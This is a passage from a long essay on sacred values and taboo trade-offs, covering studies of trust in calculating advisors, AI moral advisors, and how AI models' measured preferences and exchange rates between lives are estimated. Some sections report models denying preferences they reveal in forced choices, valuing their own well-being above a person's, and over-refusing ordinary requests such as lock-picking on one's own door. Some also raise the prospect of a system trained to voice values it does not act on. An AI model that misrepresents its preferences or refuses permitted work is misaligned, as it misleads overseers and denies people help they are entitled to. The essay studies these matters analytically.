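| Incomplete preferences | Insisting on one of two unranked options | May permit a sale | Represents gaps |
| Counting the exchange | Selling a friend for an ordinary sum | Still sells if the offer is large enough | Separates direct from indirect exchanges, but no gaps |

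Combining repairs works better than relying on one. A system could let the value of money level off, leave careers unranked, and follow a rule against selling friends, and so choose much as a thoughtful person does. None of these repairs by itself records a moral remainder, another part of the structure that a ranking leaves out.

Whether a single scale is enough depends on the system's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept one for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost and time against comfort. They worry about assistants that work across many parts of a person's life, because an assistant that added up its scores from all its tasks would have a reason to steer people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They propose that an assistant should rank its options completely within each task but have no preference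 about which task comes next. This looks promising, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build it on a large scale.

Later work adds that people's preferences change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and objects that current training methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system may win their agreement by changing what they want. If an adviser keeps asking how much money you would take for Eve, you might eventually name a sum. The adviser's utility function would then predict your choices correctly, but only because the adviser had changed how you think about your friend.

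Changing the numbers in a ranking cannot correct a wrong attitude. Raz's objection that people do not actually value their friends this way is fair if the ranking is meant to describe how a friend thinks. It is less serious if the utility function is only an outsider's summary of what she would choose. A loving friend and a cold calculator could have the same utility function, since the theorem depends only on preferences, not on the reasons for them. In Anderson's terms, the function assigns weights but does not show whether the person herself gives her friend a weight or a status.

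The attitude therefore depends on how a system reaches its decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value, such as loyalty or comfort. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, leaving some options unranked, and finally decides. A system built this way could record why it refused the billionaire. But if it refused only after finding that loyalty scored higher than the money, it would still have treated the money as a reason to give up Eve.

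A system could come closer to a friend's attitude by excluding the money from consideration, as Warner thinks friends do. Before weighing anything, it would check whether the money is offered in exchange for a friendship and, if so, refuse without scoring the money. This procedure might produce the same choices as a utility function with a very large number for Eve, but it would not require anyone to choose that number.

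## Why people distrust those who calculate, including AI advisors

Suppose two AI systems refuse every offer of money for Eve's friendship. One weighs each offer and always finds the friendship worth more, while the other refuses to weigh money against friendship at all. People may trust the two systems differently even though they make the same choices, because people may also care how a system decides. For example, people thought less of Tetlock's hospital director when he agonised over a million dollars before saving a child. Psychologists have since tested whether people trust someone less for basing decisions on their results, and more recently whether people react to AI in the same way.

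### The man on the footbridge

Most of this research uses a thought experiment from philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. If Adam pushes the stranger off the bridge, the stranger's body will stop the trolley. The stranger will die, and the workers will live.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told Americans how other people had supposedly answered the footbridge dilemma. Some had said that Adam should push the man, because it is better to save five lives than one. Others had said that he should not, because killing people is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated those who opposed pushing as more moral and more trustworthy.

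Participants also trusted partners who refused to push with more money. In a trust game, an investor can send money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. In a version with real payments, 144 participants each played with only one kind of partner. They sent 59 per cent of their money to partners who refused to push and 40 per cent to those who would push. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets confirmed the main finding in 2017.

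The result does not depend on the violence of the push, since participants also sent less money to someone who would flip a switch to drop the stranger through a trapdoor. But they did not send less to someone who would divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. Everett and colleagues attribute this difference to how the victim dies. Someone who pushes or drops the stranger uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley, whereas the worker's death is a side effect of diverting it. People may avoid partners who would use them in the same way.

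In another experiment, people preferred a partner who would break the rule against killing. In the scenario, an injured soldier is caught in a trap and begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants sent 64 per cent of their money to someone who said the commander should kill him, and 51 per cent to someone who said that killing is always wrong. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier asked either to die or to live. Participants trusted those whose advice followed his wishes, and trusted them about equally whether their reason was to reduce overall suffering or to fulfil a duty to the soldier. This is some evidence against Anderson's view that we judge an act together with the reasons for it, at least when the person affected has asked for the act.

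### Trusting people who agree with you

Agreement does not seem to fully explain whom participants trust. It could have explained the results, because most people would not push the stranger, but most would divert the trolley or kill the soldier. When Everett and colleagues checked, however, participants who would push the stranger themselves mostly showed no preference between the two kinds of partner. If agreement were the whole explanation, they should have preferred one who would also push.

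Agreement mattered far more in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), which analysed trust games played by 930 people in North America, using 32 versions of one dilemma. Gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and a doctor can vent it into a room where it will harm a single soldier instead. Participants who would vent the gas gave about 2.7 more of their ten credits to a partner who agreed with them than to one who disagreed. The difference was about 1.5 credits for participants who would not vent it.

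Most participants would vent the gas, so they agreed with the utilitarians and trusted them more overall. Psychologists use "utilitarian" for anyone who favours the sacrifice, whatever their wider moral views. It made no detectable difference whether harming the soldier was a means of saving the patients, which counts against Everett and colleagues' explanation. The main experiment used only one basic situation, but a pilot study found the same effect of agreement in the footbridge case. Agreement therefore seems to be the largest influence on trust in these experiments. Any further penalty for calculating is smaller and depends on the case.

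### Friends and political leaders

Utilitarianism also requires people to help others impartially, even at their own family's expense. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) describe a grandmother who has won $2,000 and can either pay for repairs to her grandson's car or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Participants preferred a friend or spouse who put family first, but had no such preference for a political leader.

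Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that Everett and others surveyed 23,000 people in 22 countries in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Political leaders lost trust if they supported harming people for the greater good, such as by making them carry tracing devices to slow the virus. Leaders gained trust if they said that medicine should go wherever in the world it would do the most good, rather than to their own citizens first.

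People distrust only some of those who add up benefits, depending on whether the calculation would justify harming someone and on what they need from the person calculating. A grandson wants a grandmother who will help him even when strangers need the money more, but a citizen has less reason to want a health minister who favours her own relatives.

### Deciding in three seconds

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, studied a choice much closer to the billionaire's offer. Pamela struggles to support her two children. Her rich employer is obsessed with her son Alan, which makes her suspicious. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Each of 553 students read that Pamela took either three seconds or three days to decide, and that she either accepted or refused.

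When Pamela accepted, students judged her more harshly if she had taken three seconds. When she refused, they thought slightly better of her if she had taken three seconds, but this difference could have been due to chance. The result was clearer in an earlier experiment, in which two men each found a wallet full of cash and handed it in. Participants thought better of the man who decided quickly. However, they also read that the other man could decide only after long deliberation, so they knew more about him than how long he took.

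Pamela's case helps explain why people disliked the hospital director's hesitation. Tetlock and colleagues had described him as both slow and torn, whereas Critcher and colleagues varied only how long Pamela took. Students thought she cared more about protecting her son, relative to the money, when they read that she had refused at once than when they read that she had taken three days. Observers seem to treat hesitation as a sign of temptation and to object to that more than to the delay itself.

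Hesitation can also make someone look better. In another experiment by Everett and colleagues, participants thought less badly of someone who would push the stranger if he said the decision was very difficult. His difficulty suggested that he took the rule against killing seriously. However, participants did not send him significantly more money.

### Commitment, predictability and coldness

Everett and colleagues think that people who refuse to push a stranger to his death to save five workers earn trust because they seem committed to others. A partner who would push the stranger might sacrifice you too if enough were at stake. This account fits people's preference for friends who put their friends first, and it also explains why they trusted someone who would kill a soldier who asked to die.

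People may also want partners whose behaviour they can predict. Someone who refuses to kill however many lives it would save is easier to predict than someone who weighs the consequences each time. Myers and Everett cite a 2021 study by Turpin and others, in which people saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral than those who refused the sacrifice. This difference disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable.

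Predictability cannot be the whole explanation, though. The person who said that killing is always wrong was perfectly predictable, yet people trusted him with less money in the soldier's case. Myers and Everett also asked 377 people to rate four advisors on a dilemma in which an armed man will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague. The advisors' answers to three versions of the dilemma differed as follows.

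| Advisor | Kill one to save five? | The same, if the employee is a woman? | Kill one to save 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to the employee's sex | No | Yes | No |

People most trusted the advisor who always refused, and least trusted the advisor whose answer depended on the employee's sex. The advisor who always accepted was just as consistent as the one who always refused, but earned less trust. The advisor whose answer depended on the numbers earned no more trust than the one who always accepted, although many philosophers would find such a threshold more reasonable than either extreme. A decision-maker who announces that a rule gives way when the stakes are high enough may therefore seem no safer than one without the rule.

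A third explanation is that calculating makes people look cold. According to *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment*, people see those who refuse a sacrifice as warm and those who favour it as competent. This would explain why people are more reluctant to have impartial helpers as friends than as political leaders, since a leader can do the job without being warm. This explanation overlaps with the one about commitment, because part of being warm is caring about particular people.

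A friend who would weigh the billionaire's offer seems less committed to Eve, less predictable and colder than one who refuses at once. Because all three explanations fit, people's dislike of her does not show which one is right.

### Refusing to look at the price

In 2015, Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak used game theory to explain why people might benefit from keeping a friend who will not even consider an offer. They called this behaviour "cooperating without looking".

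In a simple version of their game, your friend receives a sealed envelope each round containing an offer of money for betraying you. The offer is small nine times out of ten and large otherwise. She can open the envelope or leave it sealed, and then either stays loyal or betrays you. You see what she does and decide whether to remain friends. If you do, there is an 80 per cent chance of another round.

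| What your friend does | What she gains | What you gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | 10 | 10 |
| Betrays you for the small offer | 20 | −100 |
| Betrays you for the large offer | 200 | −100 |

With an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the friendship lasts five rounds on average, so it is worth 50 to her. If she opens the envelope, she will stay loyal to keep the friendship when she finds 20, but she will take the 200 when she finds that. She is loyal nine times out of ten, and you gain 10 each time, but you lose 100 the other time. That is an average loss of 1 per round, so you would do better to leave her.

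Now suppose you remain friends only as long as she leaves the envelope sealed and stays loyal. The average offer is worth 38 (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200), which is less than the 50 she would lose by ending the friendship. She therefore does best to leave every envelope sealed, and you gain 10 in every round. Neither of you could do better by changing your behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. In general, it requires that

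*a*/(1 − *w*) > *ps* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

where *a* is what she gains from each loyal round, *w* is the chance of another round, and *p* is the chance that the envelope contains the small offer *s* rather than the large offer *L*.

Your friend's refusal to look is worth rewarding only when large temptations are rare enough for her to give up, but common and harmful enough that you would expect to lose by trusting a friend who looks. If the large offer were only 40, she would turn it down even after seeing it, so looking would do you no harm. If it were 2,000, the average offer would be worth 218, and she would betray you without opening the envelope. If the large offer came only once in a hundred rounds, you would gain almost 9 per round from a friend who looked, and you could accept the risk.

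The game gives a practical reason to value the kind of friend Warner describes, who excludes money from consideration. It does not support Raz's claim that friendship and money are incomparable, because the friend in the game would give up the friendship for enough money. You can rely on her because she never finds out whether anyone has offered that much.

People need not work out the benefits of following moral rules without considering the costs. Everett and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured those who do this because others chose them as partners. Yet the students who judged Pamela gave her little or no extra credit for refusing at once rather than after three days, which is ample time to consider the money. People may be more forgiving than the envelope game implies, or they may think a poor mother has more excuse for considering the money.

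### The same advice from an AI

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Myers and Everett compared such systems with human advisors in four preregistered studies of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the two largest, participants read a dilemma, said what they would do, and then read advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. When the advice was the same, they trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice.

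Utilitarian advice affected trust in both humans and AI, but the effect depended on the dilemma.

| Type of dilemma | Example | Trust in utilitarian advisors, compared with others | The same, after allowing for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a group in hiding | Lower | Lower |
| Harm as a side effect | Redirecting poisonous gas from several patients towards one person | Higher | Lower |
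| Impartial help | Giving to a malaria charity instead of helping a local child get a guide dog | Lower | No clear difference |

The last column compares advisors after controlling for whether participants agreed with them. Agreement affected trust much more than the type of advice did, as Bostyn and colleagues would expect. But participants still distrusted advisors who recommended harm, though less strongly, even in cases where most participants would have done the same harm. Distrust of impartial helpers seems to come mainly from disagreement.

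Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. In the experiment with the armed man, 48.5 per cent picked the advisor who always favoured killing as the most likely to be an AI. The advisor who always refused was the most popular choice for the human.

These expectations may explain why, in one study, recommending harm reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors, after Myers and Everett controlled for agreement with the advice. If people already assume that an AI calculates, they learn little new about it from such advice. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore raise options that a human advisor would be embarrassed to mention. However, when participants agreed with an advisor, they were less confident that they would agree again next time if the advisor was an AI than if it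 was a human.

### Distrusted but persuasive

People who say they distrust an advisor may still follow its advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, wrote the advice, but some participants thought a human philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI, but the advice persuaded them equally whichever they believed had written it.

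In a second study, participants talked with a working chatbot that had earlier given them either sensible or irrelevant advice. Neither the quality of that advice nor how trustworthy they thought the chatbot was affected how persuasive it was on the next dilemma. In a third study, the chatbot's recommendations were no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and often accept it if it seems good enough. This worries them because someone who adopts a moral view without considering the reasons for it does not learn to judge for herself.

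Ratings of trust are a poor guide to how much influence an AI advisor will have. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Krügel and others in which advice changed people's judgement of the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human. It would still be reasonable to take a chatbot's advice about a small favour and reject its advice about smothering a baby.

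Distrust may also fade as AI becomes more capable. In nine studies of 3,895 people, Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people infer moral qualities from intelligence. Participants who read that a breakthrough had made an AI more intelligent rated it more moral, but also more dangerous. People may therefore come to trust a system's moral judgement because it is good at other things, even if it still treats every value as open to trade-offs.

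### Replacing the hospital director with an AI

These experiments with AI advisors don't show how people would react to an AI that weighed a child's life against a million dollars. Their dilemmas set lives against lives, or one person's needs against another's, so most are closer to tragic trade-offs, where people welcome hard thinking, than to taboo ones. Pamela's employer did offer money for a child, but Pamela was a human rather than an AI.

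People might react more harshly to an AI that calculates about something sacred than to a human who does, because they already suspect AI of calculating. They might also react less harshly. According to Myers and Everett, an earlier study by Malle and others found that people blamed an AI less than a human for making a utilitarian decision.

A direct test could repeat the hospital experiment with an AI in place of the director. Every participant would read that the AI saved Johnny. Some would read that it compared his life with the money and found the life worth more, and others that it ruled out the money without comparing the two. Running the same two versions with a human director would show whether people hold AI to a different standard. Varying how long the decision took would not be enough, because a computer can compare thousands of options in a second. Participants would need to be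 told how the AI decided.

### Whether the distrust is deserved

People who refuse to sacrifice the stranger do not seem to be better partners in the games psychologists use to measure trust. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018), participants entrusted more money to people who would not open the trapdoor, but those people returned 33 per cent of what they received, compared with 34 per cent for people who would open it. In another game, players could give part of their money to another person. Observers expected players who refused the sacrifice to give 30 per cent and players who favoured it to give 24 per cent, but they actually gave 22 and 24 per cent respectively.

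Only 72 people decided how much money to return, and the stakes were less than a dollar, so a difference might appear with more people or more money. Capraro and colleagues also mention a study in which people who refused the sacrifice cooperated more in a hypothetical group game. Everett and colleagues point out that other research links willingness to sacrifice the stranger to weaker aversion to harm and to antisocial traits. But people's answers to thought experiments may be a poor guide to what they would do. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defend their finding that such answers did not predict behaviour in a real dilemma involving mice.

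The envelope game suggests why people's reputations may not match their behaviour. A friend who leaves every envelope sealed gives up some large offers, and an untrustworthy person would have to give them up too in order to imitate her. But anyone can say in a questionnaire that killing is wrong, and Myers and Everett cite evidence that people reject sacrificial killing partly to appear warmer.

Distrust may be better founded when the advisor is an AI system. Nobody can tell from a person's opinion about a trolley problem what she would trade for what. But if a system gives a friendship a finite weight and sets no limit on the value of money, it would give up the friendship for a large enough sum. People who distrust such a system are right about what it would do, even if it has never made such a trade.

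The AI advisor people trust most may not give the best advice. Myers and Everett warn that developers might make their systems more popular by avoiding utilitarian advice, even when that advice is right. A developer could also train a system to say that friendship has no price while still weighing every offer. Testing an AI with larger and larger offers is therefore a better way to find out whether it would sell Eve than relying on what it says about the man on the footbridge.

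## How AI models handle sacred values

A chatbot can answer the questionnaires that psychologists use to study sacred values. In *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four AI models Hanselmann and Tanner's test of how hard people find different trade-offs, running each model fifteen times in April 2025. In one taboo trade-off, the model had to choose between making a factory safer for its workers and increasing production. In the matching tragic trade-off, the alternative to worker safety was reducing pollution.

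In all 60 runs, the models chose the sacred option in the taboo trade-off. They also rated the difficulty of each decision from 1 to 7.

| Model | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.06 | 5.61 | 4.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 4.88 | 5.37 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| All four | 2.30 | 4.93 | 4.69 |

People usually find tragic choices the hardest and taboo choices the easiest. GPT-4o followed this pattern in 13 of its 15 runs, but Claude did so only once, and overall the models rated tragic choices no harder than routine ones. Most of the difference from people is in the routine choices, because Hanselmann and Tanner's students rated tragic choices only slightly harder than the models did but rated the routine choice much easier. The models picked the midpoint of the scale in 31 of the 60 routine choices. A chatbot may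 find it hard to choose between two jobs because it has no salary or commute of its own.

The models rated the tragic choices as difficult, yet in 52 of 60 runs they chose the same option, which was worker safety in one version and flood protection in the other. People split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models appear to agonise while following a fixed and narrow moral code.

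This conclusion is too strong. An even split among people shows that they disagree, not that each would answer differently next time. Running one model fifteen times is more like asking one person fifteen times. A difficult choice can also have a clear answer, as it did for Eteocles when he killed his brother to save his city. The safety option was also always presented first, so the models may partly have been favouring the first option, as they did in the routine choices by 26 to 3.

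The unanimous taboo choices are also weaker evidence than they look. The experiment did not test whether a model would give up the workers' safety if the profits were large enough, so the models may have weighed the two and found safety more important. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Exchange rates between lives

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much of one thing a model would give up for another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

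They then gave every outcome *x* an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If *x* scores one point more and the variances add up to 1, it is about 84 per cent. A computer adjusts the scores until the predictions match the model's choices as closely as possible. The scores fitted the larger models best. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of preferences were circular.

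To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 points higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives get the same score as one Japanese life. This was roughly GPT-4o's exchange rate. It also valued about ten Christian lives as much as one atheist's, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

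The logarithmic curve guarantees an exchange rate because it rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so enough of one good always outweighs any fixed amount of another. A model that treated one good as emphatically better than another would not fit the curve. The researchers also left out the exchange rates of any good that the curve fitted badly. The curve closely fits the goods they kept, but only for the quantities they tested.

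### What a forced choice leaves out

A person asked to choose between ten Americans and one Japanese might refuse, or find the question offensive. A model that may reply only "A" or "B" cannot express either reaction. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a similar test of 24 models, which could answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48 to 100 per cent of the time.

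A model may have learned to give a neutral answer and still favour one side when it has to decide. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured social bias with and without the option "prefer not to answer". When the models did answer, adding the option rarely changed their preferences by more than five percentage points. If a hospital used such a model to decide which patients to treat first, the model's bias could affect those decisions even if it always answered that it had none.

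Forced choices can reveal a real bias, but they don't distinguish equal goods from incomparable ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model had no clear preference, it often chose the same letter regardless of which outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. Averaging also made the scores better at predicting other choices, which is some evidence for their interpretation. But a model that found the outcomes incomparable, or rejected the question, might answer the same way.

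*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises the same problem about people, who can feel torn yet give answers that look like firm judgements when forced to choose. The paper proposes letting them report conflict and indifference.

The small-improvement test could help distinguish the two in a model. If a model chooses a career in law and one in music equally often, researchers could add a small raise to the law career, one that the model reliably prefers to no raise, and check whether the choices still split evenly.

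### Different tasks, different rates

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores barely changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after pages of code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task.

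The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same across contexts, with saving a life still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their scores was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it had no task.

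These ratios compare scores, whereas Mazeika and colleagues counted how many lives have equal scores, so we cannot use the 2.47 to work out how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would move. It is still a reason not to treat that rate as a fixed fact about the model. Tetlock found that people's trade-offs also change with the description. There is sometimes a good reason for this, but it is hard to think of one for valuing a life more in a video script than in a news article.

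A model's scores may also have little effect on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that a single scale fitted the choices of seven models well. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. A panel of AI judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

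Texts the models wrote for outcomes they preferred won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance and suggests that the models didn't try harder for those outcomes. They were able to improve, because urging them to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The scores therefore don't seem to work as incentives.

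A model's measured preferences may still matter when it has to choose between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. The evidence best fits the view that models have fairly stable broad priorities but don't apply one fixed set of trade-offs to everything they do.

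### Confusing one kind of value with another

Anderson thinks that valuing a person differs in kind from valuing a toaster. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, cite her work and ask whether AI models keep different kinds of value separate. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasingly bad grammar. People's ratings of the grammar were almost unrelated to how moral the action was.

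Some models mixed moral judgment into their grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages.

A second set of sentences mentioned an object of known price, such as a nurse's $25 watch in a sentence about donating a kidney. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with the morality of the action (0.73) than with the price of the object (0.24). For GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, the correlations were 0.46 with morality and 0.60 with price. When Cho and colleagues suppressed the pattern of activity that represents morality inside Qwen, its economic ratings became more accurate, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with them.

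The price result is less convincing than the grammar result. The models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and someone might reasonably think that a donated kidney is worth more than a watch. The researchers compared these ratings with shop prices, not with human ratings, so we don't know whether people would have rated the sentences the same way.

The confusion also ran in only one direction. Moral value affected the ratings of grammar and price, but a high price did not make an action seem more moral. The reverse would be more worrying in a taboo trade-off, because a model might then rate letting a child die as more moral if it saved the hospital enough money. The largest commercial models did not show the confusion in their answers.

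### Rules that are exempt from weighing

Developers also try to decide in advance what a model should refuse to trade off. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. It mostly explains the reasons for acting in certain ways and leaves the model to weigh them. But it sets a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases, and the model is not meant to weigh these rules against other considerations.

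Some rules that developers set for AI models resemble protected values. For example, a developer might forbid a model from ever helping someone make a biological weapon. Like most protected values, this rule limits what the model itself does and doesn't require it to prevent every attack. The model can follow any number of such prohibitions at once by declining to help. A rule that required it to prevent attacks could conflict with a rule against spying on people, because preventing an attack might require spying.

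However, the reasons for AI models' rules may differ from people's reasons for their protected values. Anthropic wants Claude generally to put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight, ahead of its other aims because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Most people don't seem to think of their own protected values as a precaution against bad judgement.

One argument for firm rules is that they make a model more predictable. If the rates at which a model trades one value for another change between an essay and a video script, measuring them once won't reliably predict what it will do. A rule that doesn't depend on these rates avoids the problem, provided the model recognises when the rule applies.

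Firm rules can also protect a model from clever arguments. Someone who wants a weapon can try a thousand arguments, and only one has to work. If the model weighs every argument, it must find the flaw in each one. A firm rule lets it refuse even when it admits that it has no answer.

A person who cannot argue a model out of a rule may still be able to hide what he is asking for, perhaps by splitting it into innocent-looking questions. If the developer forbade every answer that might conceivably help to make a weapon, the model could not teach chemistry, just as a person who always put safety first could never cross a road. A workable rule has to cover clear cases and leave doubtful ones to judgement.

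### Whether AI should hold anything sacred

*Sacred values of future AIs*, a blog post, argues that AI systems could come to treat their values as too sacred. It applies the economist Robin Hanson's theory that groups hold together by sharing a view of something sacred. A sick person sees the details of her treatment, while her healthy friends see medicine only in general terms. They can all agree if they view it from a distance, as something noble and simple, but then nobody checks the details. Hanson's example is that Americans spend 18 per cent of their national income on medicine, although in randomised trials people who received more of it were no healthier.

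The post suggests that future AI systems might need shared values to cooperate, and might therefore treat helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as sacred. They would then make worse decisions about these values. For example, a system might refuse to tell someone how to pick the lock on her own front door because information about lock-picking could be harmful. It might also never check whether its refusals prevent harm or just send people to worse sources.

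The author presents this as speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. The idea depends on Hanson's theory being right about people and applying equally well to AI. The author also asked Claude to score how well the three values fit 62 features of sacred things, but one model's opinion is weak evidence of how future systems will behave.

The worry about bad refusals doesn't depend on the theory, though. A rule against ever discussing weapons would stop a model from helping a student with an essay on the First World War. The post recommends weighing the probability and size of the harm in each case instead. This makes sense for lock-picking, where a mistake usually does little harm, but for biological weapons it would give up a fixed rule's protection against clever arguments where a mistake could do the most harm.

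A developer can also set firm rules and still question them. A judge who refuses every bribe can still sit on a committee that reviews the law on bribery. Similarly, a model could refuse to make exceptions to a rule during a conversation, while its developer counts how many harmless requests the rule blocks and rewrites it if it blocks too many. The post itself recommends measuring the results of refusals.

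The most serious objection is that even a narrow rule will sometimes be wrong. During an epidemic, an honest scientist might need forbidden information to develop a treatment, and a model with a firm rule would refuse her. A defender of the rule can reply that the model usually cannot tell her from a liar with the same story, and that she may have other ways to get the information. This is a good reply while both points hold, but the case for an exception would be much stronger if the model could reliably check who she was and she had no other source.

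People who defend the rule this way have weighed in advance the harm it prevents against the good it blocks. Raz and Anderson would want more from a friend than a rule justified by such weighing, but a developer can have good reason to adopt one without deciding whether the values it protects are incomparable with others.

Firm prohibitions help less with tragic choices, where declining to act may also leave someone to die. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that a model could warn users that a question is morally ambiguous and not recommend an answer. This is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to leave home or care for a parent, but less useful to a hospital with one liver and two dying children. There, a model could set out the reasons for each choice and remind the hospital's director what he will owe to the family of the child he passes over.
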